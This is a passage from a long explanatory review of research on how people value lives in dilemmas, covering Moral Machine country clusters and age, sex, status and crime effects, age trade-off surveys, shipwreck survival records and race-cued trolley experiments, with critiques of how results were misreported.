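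The average does, however, set a minimum for the share of respondents who lean towards the young. If a share s of respondents spare the young more often than not, they can contribute at most s to the overall figure, and the others at most half of 1 − s. The total can reach 0.745 only if s is at least 0.49, so at least about half of the answers came from people who lean towards the young. The same reasoning applies to any contrast with two opposed sides. An AMCE of 0.10 guarantees only that a tenth of respondents lean that way, and the other nine tenths may have no preference. The results for sex and fitness are therefore much weaker evidence of a shared preference than the results for age.

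A single average for age also hides variation between scenes. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) breaks down Moral Machine answers by crossing signal. In one set of age dilemmas with female characters, between 87 and 94 per cent of answers spared the young when they were crossing legally, compared with between 53 and 72 per cent, depending on the version, when they were crossing illegally. Many people who favour the young apparently do so only if the young have kept the rules.

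### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then put the nine on a common scale, so that each score showed how far a country was above or below the average country. A clustering program began with every country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. Near the end, three remained:

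- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, China and Taiwan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, together with France and a number of territories with French ties.

The names are only approximate. A finer division into nine groups puts Brazil with Poland and Russia, and Vietnam with Britain and the United States. Vietnam also differed from its neighbours on the footbridge case. When the team compared the nine groups with an established map of the world's cultures, 59 per cent of countries belonged to the culture most common in their group, far more than random grouping would produce.

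Countries in the Southern cluster preferred sparing women and fit people more strongly than the other clusters did, but their preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. The clusters hardly differed in their preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who cross legally.

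The preference for sparing the young is weaker in the Eastern countries but not reversed, though this result has often been misreported. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* said that people in these countries were more likely to prefer saving older people over the young, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* made the same claim about the Chinese and Japanese. Ng and Kasneci (2026) checked the open data in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* and found that the AMCEs for sparing the young, more people and people of higher status are above zero in all 130 countries. Kim and colleagues, who compared the human answers with those of language models, also found every average preference above zero in both East and West.

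The mistake is understandable, because the project's results website doesn't display the AMCEs themselves. It rescales them across 117 countries:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

Scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, so a 0 doesn't necessarily mean that a country has no preference. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people, but Ng and Kasneci trace that score to an AMCE of 0.374, which by the earlier calculation means that Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69 per cent of the time. Rankings also show only relative strength. Quartz reported that China came 115th out of 117 countries for sparing the young, but Chinese visitors may still have preferred to spare them.

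### Why countries might differ

Awad and colleagues looked for features of countries that correlate with their respondents' answers. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same countries and equals 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Feature of the country | Preference that is stronger where the feature is greater | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
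| Individualism | More characters over fewer | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Younger over older | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Crossing legally over illegally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per head | Crossing legally over illegally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Higher status over lower | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Female over male | 0.29 | 104 |

Awad and colleagues suggest an explanation for each correlation. Collectivist cultures put more emphasis on respect for older people, which would weaken the preference for the young. People in countries with weak institutions see rules broken more often, so they may be more forgiving of a pedestrian who crosses on red. The measure of women's health combines life expectancy with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which falls where parents abort female foetuses or kill baby girls. They suggest that where women's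 lives are less devalued in this way, people treat men as more expendable in the dilemmas.

The finding on inequality has several possible explanations. People who live with a wide gap between rich and poor may come to see it as normal, or egalitarian norms may shape both a country's incomes and its citizens' answers. A third possibility, from the supplement, is that wealthy people were more likely to visit the website, especially in unequal countries. The correlation would then partly reflect who answered, with rich respondents sparing people like themselves.

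These relationships are moderate. A rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law, a large difference between countries, goes with an increase of only 3.4 percentage points in the preference for people who cross legally. Data from a hundred countries are also not fully independent, because neighbours share much of their history. According to the supplement, the more closely a country's population is related to that of the United States, the more its answers resemble American ones (ρ = 0.58). A few regional blocs could therefore produce much of a correlation. Awad and colleagues report that the results hold when they control for several other national characteristics, but they do not claim to have found the causes.

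### Who answered, and how much it matters

As in the trolley survey on the same website, visitors chose to take part, and most of those who filled in the optional survey were young men who had been to college. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Countries with the most visitors, among them the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, count most in the worldwide figures. A "global preference" here means the average visitor's preference, which could differ from that of the average person worldwide.

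Awad and colleagues concede that the sample is not representative, but they give several reasons for taking the results seriously. First, they analysed survey answers from 492,921 people, grouped by age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and found that none of the nine preferences changed direction in any group. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education, only the small preference for sparing pedestrians changed much.

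This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main results. But it doesn't show whether people who enjoy judging imaginary crashes think like people of the same age, sex and income who would close the page. Someone who finds it offensive to choose between a homeless person and an executive is probably less likely to finish a session, and reweighting by census data can't correct for that. The team acknowledges the assumption behind reweighting in the supplement, and could make the correction only for the United States.

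Their second argument is that the answers match known cultural regions and economic statistics, a pattern that random clicking would not produce. This shows that the data contain real information about differences between countries, but it is weaker evidence for the size of each AMCE. If the website attracted people in every country who were unusually willing to rank lives, the differences between countries could be accurate even if every AMCE was too high.

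The third argument is that young, well-connected, technically minded people are the most likely early buyers of self-driving cars, so their opinions matter more than most. This has some force for predicting what manufacturers can sell, but much less for deciding what rules a society should adopt, because the cars will also endanger pedestrians who would never buy one. Those pedestrians include elderly people, whom the respondents were less inclined to save than the young. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word. They add, in the accepted manuscript, that opinions may change once real cars have killed identifiable people.

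## How much does a victim's age matter to people?

In the early 1990s, economists asked the public how many older people they would give up to save one younger person, which the Moral Machine's age result doesn't show. They asked because governments need some way of comparing health and safety programmes that save people of different ages. Respondents were typically willing to give up several older people for each younger one. Psychologists later found that people who prefer to save the young don't always prefer to save the youngest.

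### How many older people for one younger person?

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported a telephone survey of 1,000 American households in autumn 1991. Interviewers described two medical programmes that cost the same and said there was only enough money for one. Programme A would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds for some respondents, and 40-year-olds for others. Programme B would save people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds, and the interviewers varied the number saved.

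| 60-year-olds saved for each younger person | Chose the 20-year-olds | Chose the 40-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 17.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |

Saving three 60-year-olds preserves about as many years of life as saving one 20-year-old, so someone who wanted only to save the most years would be indifferent at that ratio and choose the older group at any higher one. Yet 86 per cent chose the 20-year-olds at three to one, and a majority still did at five to one. Cropper and colleagues estimated that the median respondent would be indifferent between saving one 20-year-old and about seven 60-year-olds, more than double the ratio at which the years saved are equal. The median was also about seven 60-year-olds for one 40-year-old, although saving two would have preserved as many years.

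The median of seven is a rough figure. Support for the young drops steeply between three and five to one and then changes little, so a slightly different sample could have moved the median a long way. Four in ten people still chose the younger group at thirty to one, which in the version with 40-year-olds meant giving up 120,000 years of life to save 7,600. They may put the young first whatever the numbers, or they may have stopped taking in the numbers over the telephone. Self-interest probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the rate at which people traded lives was unrelated to their own age.

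A much larger survey found a weaker preference for saving the young. In *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 14,000 people in 12 countries, including Brazil, China and Uganda, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents could give a life-saving vaccine either to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each. In Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, the researchers report that about two thirds of respondents chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, people valued saving the 55-year-old as much as saving about two and a half 75-year-olds, compared with three if they had counted only years of life.

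So Americans in 1991 favoured the young by more than the years of life at stake would explain, while people in most of the 12 countries favoured them by less. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a 55-year-old, unlike a 20-year-old, has already had much of a normal lifespan. The pandemic may also have affected answers, since some respondents probably thought older people needed the vaccine more.

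Parra-Mujica and colleagues also varied whether the people at risk had jobs. When both had the same employment status, respondents valued one 55-year-old as much as just over two 75-year-olds. The figure rose above three when only the 55-year-old worked, and when only the 75-year-old worked, many respondents preferred to save the 75-year-old. If respondents to surveys that give only ages picture the younger person at work and the older one in retirement, some of their apparent preference for youth is a preference for people with jobs.

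### Do babies come first?

Cropper and colleagues suspected that the value people place on saving someone might rise with age before it falls, for example because 30-year-olds are often raising children. In a separate poll around Washington, D.C., the median respondent traded eleven 60-year-olds for one 30-year-old, more than for a 20-year-old or a 40-year-old. They therefore fitted a curve in which the value of saving a person of age A is:

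V(A) = A^(ω − 1) × exp(−ψ × A^ω)

The first factor grows with age and the second shrinks, so the curve has a peak. Its position is:

A* = [(ω − 1) / (ψ × ω)]^(1/ω)

The estimates were ω = 2.6 and ψ = 0.000104, which put the most valued age at 28.

That peak deserves little weight. The figure for 30-year-olds came from a different sample from the figures for 20- and 40-year-olds, and no question mentioned anyone under 20. The formula also gives a newborn a value of zero whatever the respondents think, and with these estimates it values a five-year-old at only about one and a half 60-year-olds. The survey is good evidence that people value young adults well above 60-year-olds, but it doesn't show how they value children.

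In *Valuing different human lives* (2014), Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy report that across several studies people generally put children before adults, but often put older children before younger ones. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes one of their dilemmas, in which a doctor has a single dose of an antiviral drug and three dying patients: an infant, a ten-year-old and a 35-year-old. Most people would save the ten-year-old, and the age group that people most wanted to save was nine to twelve.

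In other experiments, people put babies first. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* (Navarick and Moreno, 2022) describes one in which Eugene Burnstein and colleagues asked people to imagine a burning building with three people in different rooms and time to rescue only one. Willingness to help fell in a straight line from infancy to the age of 75. But most of the people in the building were the participant's relatives, and how people feel about a baby in their family may be a poor guide to how they choose between strangers. The baby's first place in the Moral Machine doesn't settle the question either, because the baby was compared with an adult. Goodwin and Landy's dilemma is the more direct test.

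Health surveys disagree about whether people give children priority over adults. *Methodological challenges surrounding QALY estimation for paediatric economic evaluation*, a 2022 review, finds some evidence that priority follows an inverted U with age, peaking somewhere between infancy and old age. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is.) De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative study to understand public views*, point out that some of the surveys supporting priority for children include nobody under five. They also cite a study in which participants put adults of 40 and 70 ahead of ten-year-olds. The decline from young adulthood to old age is therefore much better established than anything about the first ten years of life.

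The decline also appears when people judge whom to kill. Kawai, Kubo and Kubo-Kawai (2014), in *Granny dumping*, gave Japanese participants trolley dilemmas in which the one person who would die to save five was a man of 70, a man of 20, a disabled man of 20 or a boy of five. More people accepted sacrificing the 70-year-old than any of the others, and fewest accepted sacrificing the boy. According to Navarick and Moreno, however, the ratings for the boy and the two 20-year-olds did not differ significantly, so the experiment shows a difference between the old man and the others but gives little evidence that people distinguish a child from a young adult. Most surveys about age cover only whom to save, and Goodwin and Landy found that people regard individuals as more equal, though still not completely equal, in their right not to be harmed than in their claim to be saved.

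### Why do people prefer the young?

Kawai and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that people were implicitly predicting how much longer each victim would live. A child has more years left than a pensioner, but she has also lived fewer, is more helpless and has nobody depending on her. The results would look much the same if people had been thinking about how long each victim had already lived.

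Two comparisons are more useful. One is Goodwin and Landy's choice between an infant and an older child. The other is from *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 763 people in the United Kingdom during the first wave of COVID-19. Two patients needed the only ventilator, and respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin. In one set of cases, the patients differed in age but had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. The table shows what each explanation would predict on its own.

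| What people might care about | Infant or ten-year-old? | Aged 55 or 82, with equal years left? |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | Infant | No preference |
| Years already lived | Infant | 55-year-old |
| Vulnerability and innocence | Infant | 82-year-old, if either |
| Dependants | No preference | No preference |
| What others have invested in the person so far | Ten-year-old | 82-year-old, if either |
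| **What most people chose** | **Ten-year-old** | **55-year-old** |

None of the five explanations predicts both results.

**Years left and years lived.** In three pairs of patients with equal life expectancies but a wide age gap, between 71 and 79 per cent of Wilkinson's respondents chose the younger patient. When the patients were 71 and 72, 65 per cent tossed the coin. Taken at face value, this means that the number of years already lived matters to people in its own right. But some respondents may not have believed that a patient of 82 could expect to live as long as one of 55, and the survey could not identify them. Respondents also cared about years left. When only life expectancy differed, and by ten years or more, 78 to 83 per cent chose the patient who would live longer.

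Interviews support the idea that people think about both. De Silva and colleagues asked 41 Australians to think aloud while they chose between extending the lives of adults and of people aged one month to 24 years. Some worked out how old each group would be after treatment, and some tried to even out people's chances over a lifetime. Some looked for the largest proportional gain, which favours a four-year-old over a 55-year-old if both would gain five years.

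**Investment and relationships.** Both the years left and the years lived favour an infant over a ten-year-old, so something else must explain why people chose the older child. When Goodwin and Landy asked participants to think aloud, they gave three reasons: others had invested more in the older child, and that child had better developed social relationships and understood death better. Further experiments showed that each of these separately affected how much people valued a life. A statistical analysis of two more studies suggested that relationships explained most of the preference, but this evidence is weaker than the experiments because it relies on correlations between people's ratings. People in the Australian interviews also mentioned awareness of death and the effect on the family.

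These reasons explain why the value people place on a life might rise during childhood but not why it falls afterwards, since a 35-year-old normally has more relationships than a ten-year-old and understands death at least as well. A plausible explanation for both is that people also consider the years left or the years lived. Relationships and investment grow quickly in the first decade while the years left slowly shrink, so value could peak in late childhood. None of these studies tested the combination directly.

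**Vulnerability and innocence.** Navarick and Moreno asked 431 Californian students to choose between an 8-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman after a mass shooting, when a hospital could treat only one of them in time. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their likelihood of choosing the girl at 4.16 and the woman at 2.52. In another scenario, the same two patients needed help getting to the bathroom, and only one nurse was free. The preference for the girl disappeared when both had a high risk of falling, and it reversed when the risk was moderate.

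People seem to consider how much each person stands to lose from the particular danger. A child who dies loses more years, whereas a fall may well do more harm to an old woman. If people favoured children simply because they are innocent or endearing, the girl should have kept her advantage when death was unlikely. The experiment can't separate the effect of years left from that of years lived, because both stop mattering to the choice when nobody is likely to die.

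In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave life-or-death choices to 253 children aged five to ten and to their mothers. The older children, like the mothers, favoured younger people more consistently than the younger children did. Cao and colleagues suggest that children gradually come to understand that old people have less time left. Another possible explanation is that older children have had longer to learn what adults approve of. The strength of the preference also depended on whether the question was whom to save or whom to leave behind.

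People consider whether a victim has dependants. In Wilkinson's survey, 80 per cent gave the ventilator to a patient with three young children over a similar patient with none, and 18 per cent chose to toss a coin. Parents in the Australian interviews often stressed that adults have people to care for. Cropper and colleagues suggested that this could help to explain why Americans valued 30-year-olds so highly. Children have no dependants, so people who put a ten-year-old before a 35-year-old must have some other reason.

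People also give age less weight when they judge it as a principle. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) first asked 525 people in the United Kingdom to list what doctors should consider. Age was the most common answer, given by 81 per cent, although the instructions had used it as an example. Some 64 per cent of the explanations were medical, such as a better prospect of recovery. The researchers then asked 505 other people whether being older than the other patient should count for or against someone. Only 21 per cent said it should count against them, and the average answer slightly favoured the older patient.

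Wilkinson's respondents lived in the same country as Chan's, answered in the same year and also had a neutral option, yet more than 70 per cent chose the younger patient when the age gap was wide. The wording of the questions may explain this. Wilkinson and colleagues gave exact ages and asked for a choice between two patients, while Chan and colleagues asked about being "older" in general, which could mean a gap of two years or fifty. Some people may also have seen old age as a sign of greater need. A strong preference for a patient of 55 over one of 82 doesn't imply support for a rule that older patients should come second.

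## How much do a victim's sex and social standing matter to people?

Visitors to the Moral Machine spared women more often than men and executives more often than homeless people, though both preferences are harder to justify than sparing the young. In smaller experiments, most people save the woman when they have to pick between a man and a woman, but the difference nearly disappears when they rate the two separately. People care far more about a victim's crimes than about a victim's poverty.

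### Pushing a man or a woman

In *Moral Chivalry* (2016), FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues gave the footbridge case to 50 Americans and asked whether they would push a male or a female bystander. Eighty-eight per cent chose the man, and male and female participants answered alike. One participant explained that "women are fragile and it would be morally wrong" to push one.

The 88 per cent figure measures how many people favour sparing the woman, not how strongly they favour it. Someone who thinks the two lives are almost equal and chooses by habit counts as much as someone who would let ten men die to save one woman.

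The team then gave 152 other people a story with only one bystander, described as a man, a woman or just a person. On a ten-point scale, willingness to push averaged 3.3 for the man and 3.0 for the woman. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Here d is only about 0.1, a difference that would often arise by chance between groups of some 50 people. FeldmanHall and colleagues do report a significant effect of the bystander's sex, but their test compares all three versions at once, and willingness to push was highest, at 4.3, for the person of unstated sex. A wish to protect women wouldn't explain why people are more willing to push "a person" than "a man".

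The hospital study by Navarick and Moreno had a larger sample and a similar result. One pair of shooting victims was a teenage boy and a teenage girl, both strangers. On average, the students rated their likelihood of choosing the girl at 3.38 out of 5 and the boy at 3.21 (d = 0.19). They rated the two about equally deserving, and roughly 68 per cent made no distinction on either scale. Three quarters of the students were women, and on the Moral Machine women favoured female characters more strongly than men did, so a balanced sample might have shown a smaller gap.

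*Evolution and the Trolley Problem* (2010) reports two even larger studies, with 652 and 956 participants, which varied the sex, age and family ties of the one person on the side track. People were less willing to sacrifice someone who was young, a relative or their current partner. The abstract lists these effects but none for sex. In life-and-death dilemmas, then, people strongly favor women when they compare a man and a woman directly, but show little or no such preference when they consider one victim at a time.

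### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall and colleagues also ran an experiment in which sparing someone cost real money. They gave 57 British volunteers £20 each to use over 20 rounds, with £1 at stake in each round. Giving up the whole pound cancelled an electric shock to another person, and giving up part of it made the shock weaker. The experimenters promised to multiply whatever was left by up to ten, so a volunteer who gave up nothing could receive up to £200. Some volunteers watched video of a man receiving the shocks, and others watched a woman.

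Those who watched the man kept £12.54 on average, and those who watched the woman kept £8.76. That is a large effect (d = 0.82), but with only 57 volunteers the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 1.4. All the volunteers in a group also watched the same victim, so the experiment compares one particular man with one particular woman. The team had checked that the two showed similar signs of pain, and other raters found the man more attractive and more approachable, which ought to have helped him. An online version of the task gave the same result, which lends some support to the direction of the effect.

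Graso, Reynolds and Aquino (2023) studied milder harms in *Worth the Risk?*. In their first study, participants read about a training programme that cut harassment, gossip and discrimination at work by 36 per cent. Some employees found it offensive and suffered psychologically as a result. Half of the participants read that these employees were men, and the other half read that they were women. Participants then rated their support for the programme on a seven-point scale. The second study described five treatments and policies, on matters such as chronic pain and education, that helped one sex and harmed the other. In the third, the programmes helped children, patients or old people but harmed those who cared for them.

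| Study | Participants | Extra support when the harm fell on men | Effect size | Who showed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace training | 160 | 0.57 points | d = 0.39 | Women only |
| One sex gains, the other loses | 233 | 0.36 points | r = 0.26 | Women only |
| Carers bear the cost | 225 | 0.25 points | r = 0.12 | Women and men |

(The r is a correlation.)

In the workplace study, women's support averaged 4.64 when men were harmed and 3.10 when women were. Men's support differed little, averaging 4.44 and 4.31. The difference in women's support was smaller in the third study, but Graso and colleagues had expected it to disappear, because that study covered nursing, child care and looking after the old, where society has traditionally expected women to make the sacrifices.

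The second study can't show whether participants were protecting women from harm or trying to help them, since every treatment that harmed one sex benefited the other. The third is more informative because the people who benefited were children, patients and the elderly. All three studies recruited Americans online early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Graso and colleagues ask for replication before anyone draws strong conclusions. Still, the results of all three were in the same direction, and the team registered its plans for the first and third studies in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the desired result.

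### Who survived when ships sank

"Women and children first" is the best-known rule for ranking lives by sex, and it owes much of its fame to the *Titanic*, where about 70 per cent of the women and children survived but only 20 per cent of the men. To find out whether the *Titanic* was typical, Elinder and Erixson collected records of 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board, for *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012).

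Women's higher survival rate on the *Titanic* was not typical of shipwrecks. Across the other ships studied, 17.9 per cent of women survived, compared with 34.6 per cent of men, excluding the *Lusitania*, which, like the *Titanic*, other researchers had already studied. Women did better than men on only two of the 18 ships, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and they made up just 1.4 per cent of the *Birkenhead*'s passengers. They did worse on 11 ships, and there was no clear difference on the other five. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Children seem to have had the lowest survival rate on the nine ships with figures for them.

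Economists had earlier attributed women's better survival on the *Titanic* to its slow sinking. Kluger's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* describes how Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two ships, which carried similar numbers of people and each lost about two thirds of them. They compared each group's chances with those of third-class passengers aged 35 or over who were travelling without children. On the *Titanic*, women aged 16 to 35 had a 48.3 per cent advantage over this reference group, while men of the same age did 6.5 per cent worse. On the *Lusitania* the sexes were nearly level, with an advantage of 10.4 per cent for young women and 7.9 per cent for young men. The *Titanic* took two hours and 40 minutes to sink and the *Lusitania* 18 minutes. The economists argued that a rush of adrenaline makes people save themselves at first, and that manners return only once it wears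 off.

With only two ships to compare, almost any difference between them could be the cause. A torpedo sank the *Lusitania* in wartime, and its passengers all knew what had happened to the *Titanic*. When Elinder and Erixson tested the effect of sinking time in their larger set of ships, women did no better on those that sank slowly.

They put more weight on the captain's orders. The captain of the *Titanic* ordered that women and children be saved first, and officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. In the fullest version of their analysis, such an order improved women's chances of survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. But in a simpler version the improvement was only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, and captains gave the order on just three ships in the main sample. The captain of the *Lusitania* also gave it, to little apparent effect.

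None of this proves that men at sea cared less about women than about other men. Getting off a listing ship takes strength and speed, and women in earlier periods wore heavier clothes and had fewer chances to learn to swim. Elinder and Erixson think this may be why women's relative chances improved by seven or eight points after the First World War. They concede that a small disadvantage for women would have been ambiguous, since the rule might still have saved some of them. But they argue, reasonably, that a survival rate half that of men is too low to fit a rule that most men obeyed. Giving up a place in a lifeboat also differs from pushing a man off a bridge in a dilemma, because it means sacrificing oneself rather than somebody else.

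### Frailty, chivalry or childbearing?

The participant who called women fragile offered one explanation for the experimental results. In follow-up surveys, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people believe women tolerate pain less well than men (d = 0.98), which could explain why volunteers paid more to spare a woman electric shocks. That belief can't explain a preference on the footbridge, where the victim dies whether male or female, or the results of the workplace study, in which participants judged the programme equally harmful to men and women but accepted it less readily when it harmed women.

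FeldmanHall and colleagues favor the explanation that people follow a social rule that women deserve protection. Their respondents said that, by society's standards, hurting a woman for money is less acceptable (d = 0.37) and less fair (d = 0.34) than hurting a man. When asked who should leave a sinking ship first, all but one said women or gave no order. Yet people who read about a woman receiving shocks found the story no more upsetting than people who read about a man. These results fit a learned rule better than a gut reaction, although respondents who report society's standards may not share them.

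Men showed the preference for sparing women no more strongly than women did, which is evidence against chivalry in the old sense of a code of conduct for men. Men and women did not differ reliably in either of the footbridge studies, and in Graso's first two studies only women showed the preference. Graso and colleagues suggest that women are more loyal to their own sex than men are to theirs. In the second study, participants who called themselves feminists or strongly favoured equality also showed a larger difference, perhaps because they wanted to make up for past injustice to women, a different motive from chivalry that could lead to the same choice.

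The remaining explanation is that women bear children. HeraldNet's *Women and children first?* reports that Torgler believes a "procreation instinct" makes people value women of childbearing age, because the species depends on them. Frey, Savage and Torgler found that these women survived the *Titanic* more often than other women. But younger women could probably also climb the stairs faster, and some may have had small children with them. The burning-building experiment by Eugene Burnstein and colleagues is better evidence, though it was mostly about relatives. According to Navarick and Moreno, participants preferred to rescue females, but only up to the age of menopause, as the theory predicts. The difference was at most about 0.3 on a three-point scale.

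Women's ability to bear children may therefore be part of why people favor them when lives are at stake, but it can hardly explain why people mind more when a training course offends women than when it offends men. It also predicts a clear preference for saving a teenage girl over a teenage boy, but most of Navarick and Moreno's students had no clear preference. Pregnancy itself cannot explain the Moral Machine's sex effect, because the dilemmas about sex included no pregnant women.

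### Status, usefulness and desert

Someone who saves a doctor rather than a criminal may be considering any of three things: how useful each person is, what each deserves, and what status each has, meaning how highly other people rank them. The pairs of victims that researchers have used mix these three to different degrees.

| Pair | Status | Usefulness | Desert | Whom people favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
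| Executive and homeless person | Differs | May differ | No stated difference | Executive |
| Man with a home and homeless man | Differs | No stated difference | No stated difference | Neither |
| Policeman and mass shooter | Differs | Differs | Differs | Policeman, by a wide margin |
| Stranger and criminal | Differs | May differ | Differs | Stranger |
| Stranger and disliked person | No stated difference | No stated difference | No stated difference | Neither |

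In the best-known experiment on low-status victims, Mina Cikara and colleagues (2010) asked how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save five. According to Navarick and Moreno's summary, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the victim belonged to a group other than their own, above all a group that people see as neither warm nor competent. They thought it most acceptable to sacrifice homeless people and least acceptable to sacrifice someone else to save them.

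Navarick and Moreno expected to find the same bias in their hospital scenario, where one patient was "a man who lives on the streets" and the other "a man who has a home". They found almost none. The students' likelihood of choosing each man averaged 3.29 and 3.41 out of 5 (d = 0.04), and they rated the two about equally deserving (d = 0.05). The sample was large enough that it would probably have revealed an effect as small as d = 0.14.

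Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Cikara's participants judged a killing, while Navarick and Moreno's students allocated treatment in a hospital, where most people expect equal care. The students also rated each man separately and could say that they would rather flip a coin. And the gap in status between a homeless man and a man with a home is much smaller than the gap between a homeless man and an executive. More than one study has found that people value homeless lives less, but the finding depends heavily on the situation and on whom the homeless person is compared with.

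Shipwrecks also provide some evidence on status, though it is hard to interpret. Kluger reports that first-class passengers on the *Titanic* had a 43.9 per cent better chance of surviving than the reference group, while those on the *Lusitania* had an 11.5 per cent worse chance. Elinder and Erixson found that first-class passengers were generally more likely to survive across a wider set of ships. But third-class passengers had further to climb to the lifeboats, so they could have died more often even if nobody valued their lives less.

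Experiments that isolate the effect of a victim's usefulness are hard to find. The Moral Machine's published result on status leaves out doctors. The policeman in the hospital can protect people in future, but he has also just stopped a massacre, and students may have wanted to reward him for that. Parra-Mujica's respondents favoured people with jobs, but a job gives someone social standing as well as benefiting others. A clean test would compare two patients with the same social standing and equally good records, only one of whom has skills that other people urgently need.

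The hospital study found its widest gap between the policeman and the man who had shot the other victims. The students rated their likelihood of choosing the policeman at 4.25 out of 5 and the shooter at 1.59. Their deservingness ratings were 4.48 and 1.90. Navarick and Moreno report effect sizes of 0.76 for likelihood and 0.65 for deservingness, but dividing the gaps by the standard deviation of the ratings, as in the usual definition of d, gives about 2.0 and 1.5. By comparison, the likelihood ratings were 4.48 for the student's own teenage daughter and 2.50 for a girl the student did not know.

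This pair is too extreme to show what people think about ordinary offenders. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, used a vaguer description, "a criminal". They asked 65 Chinese students whether to let one person be badly hurt to protect five strangers from a rolling ball. The student could either push the person into the ball's path from a footbridge or pull a string to divert the ball onto another track, where the person was standing. Each student answered for five victims. The percentages below follow from the comparisons published in the paper.

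| The one person is | Would push | Would divert the ball |
|---|---|---|
| A relative | 5% | 11% |
| A best friend | 5% | 14% |
| A stranger | 32% | 51% |
| Someone the student dislikes | 37% | 52% |
| A criminal | 57% | 71% |

Students were 20 to 25 percentage points more willing to harm a criminal than a stranger. They treated someone they disliked almost the same as a stranger, so dislike alone doesn't explain the result. The case of the homeless man in the hospital suggests that social status can't easily explain all of it either. People seem to hold a victim's crime against them, although some may have thought the criminal would go on to hurt others, which is a concern about consequences rather than about what the criminal deserves.

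This effect is among the better supported ones. Hao and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with 306 more students and then with another 628. In the last experiment each student judged only one kind of victim, so the differences did not arise simply from comparing a criminal with a friend. The second experiment also measured how well the students knew each victim and how they felt about them. Students protected disliked or unfamiliar people more than those feelings would have predicted, which is the "latent fairness" in the paper's title.

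As with the father in Sharp's railway case, the low figures for relatives and friends do not necessarily mean that the students ranked those lives above a stranger's.

### Victims whose names suggest their race

In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) told 88 Californian students about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save a hundred musicians. In one version the man is called Tyrone Payton and the musicians belong to the New York Philharmonic, while in the other he is called Chip Ellsworth III and they belong to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story never mentions race. Students on the political left approved of the sacrifice more when the victim was Chip. More conservative students did not reliably distinguish between the two victims.

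The two orchestras complicate the comparison, so a second story changed only the victim's name. In it, passengers on a sinking lifeboat must decide whether to throw out a man too badly injured to survive. Among 176 students and members of the public, liberals again accepted Chip's death more readily than Tyrone's, but the effect was about half as large as before. In both studies the difference between liberals and conservatives was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). Both samples also leaned slightly to the left, so "conservative" is a relative term here.

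"Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white, so liberals may have been less sorry for a man born to privilege. Of the people the researchers asked to guess the men's race, 79 per cent took Chip to be white and only 64 per cent took Tyrone to be black. Whichever cue mattered, the people who made a distinction favoured the man from the group with less power, so people do not always put high-status victims first.

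Uhlmann and colleagues think people use whichever moral principle supports the verdict they already prefer. Liberals who read both versions of the story showed the bias in their first answer and then gave a matching second answer, as though they felt bound by the principle they had just endorsed. In another experiment, conservatives accepted the unintended killing of Iraqi civilians more readily than that of American civilians, while liberals showed no significant difference.

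Few of these participants would have defended ranking lives by race. The researchers had first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm one person for the greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not count, 80 per cent said the same about sex, and only 38 per cent said so about age.

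## Do people want lives ranked, or does the forced choice make it look so?

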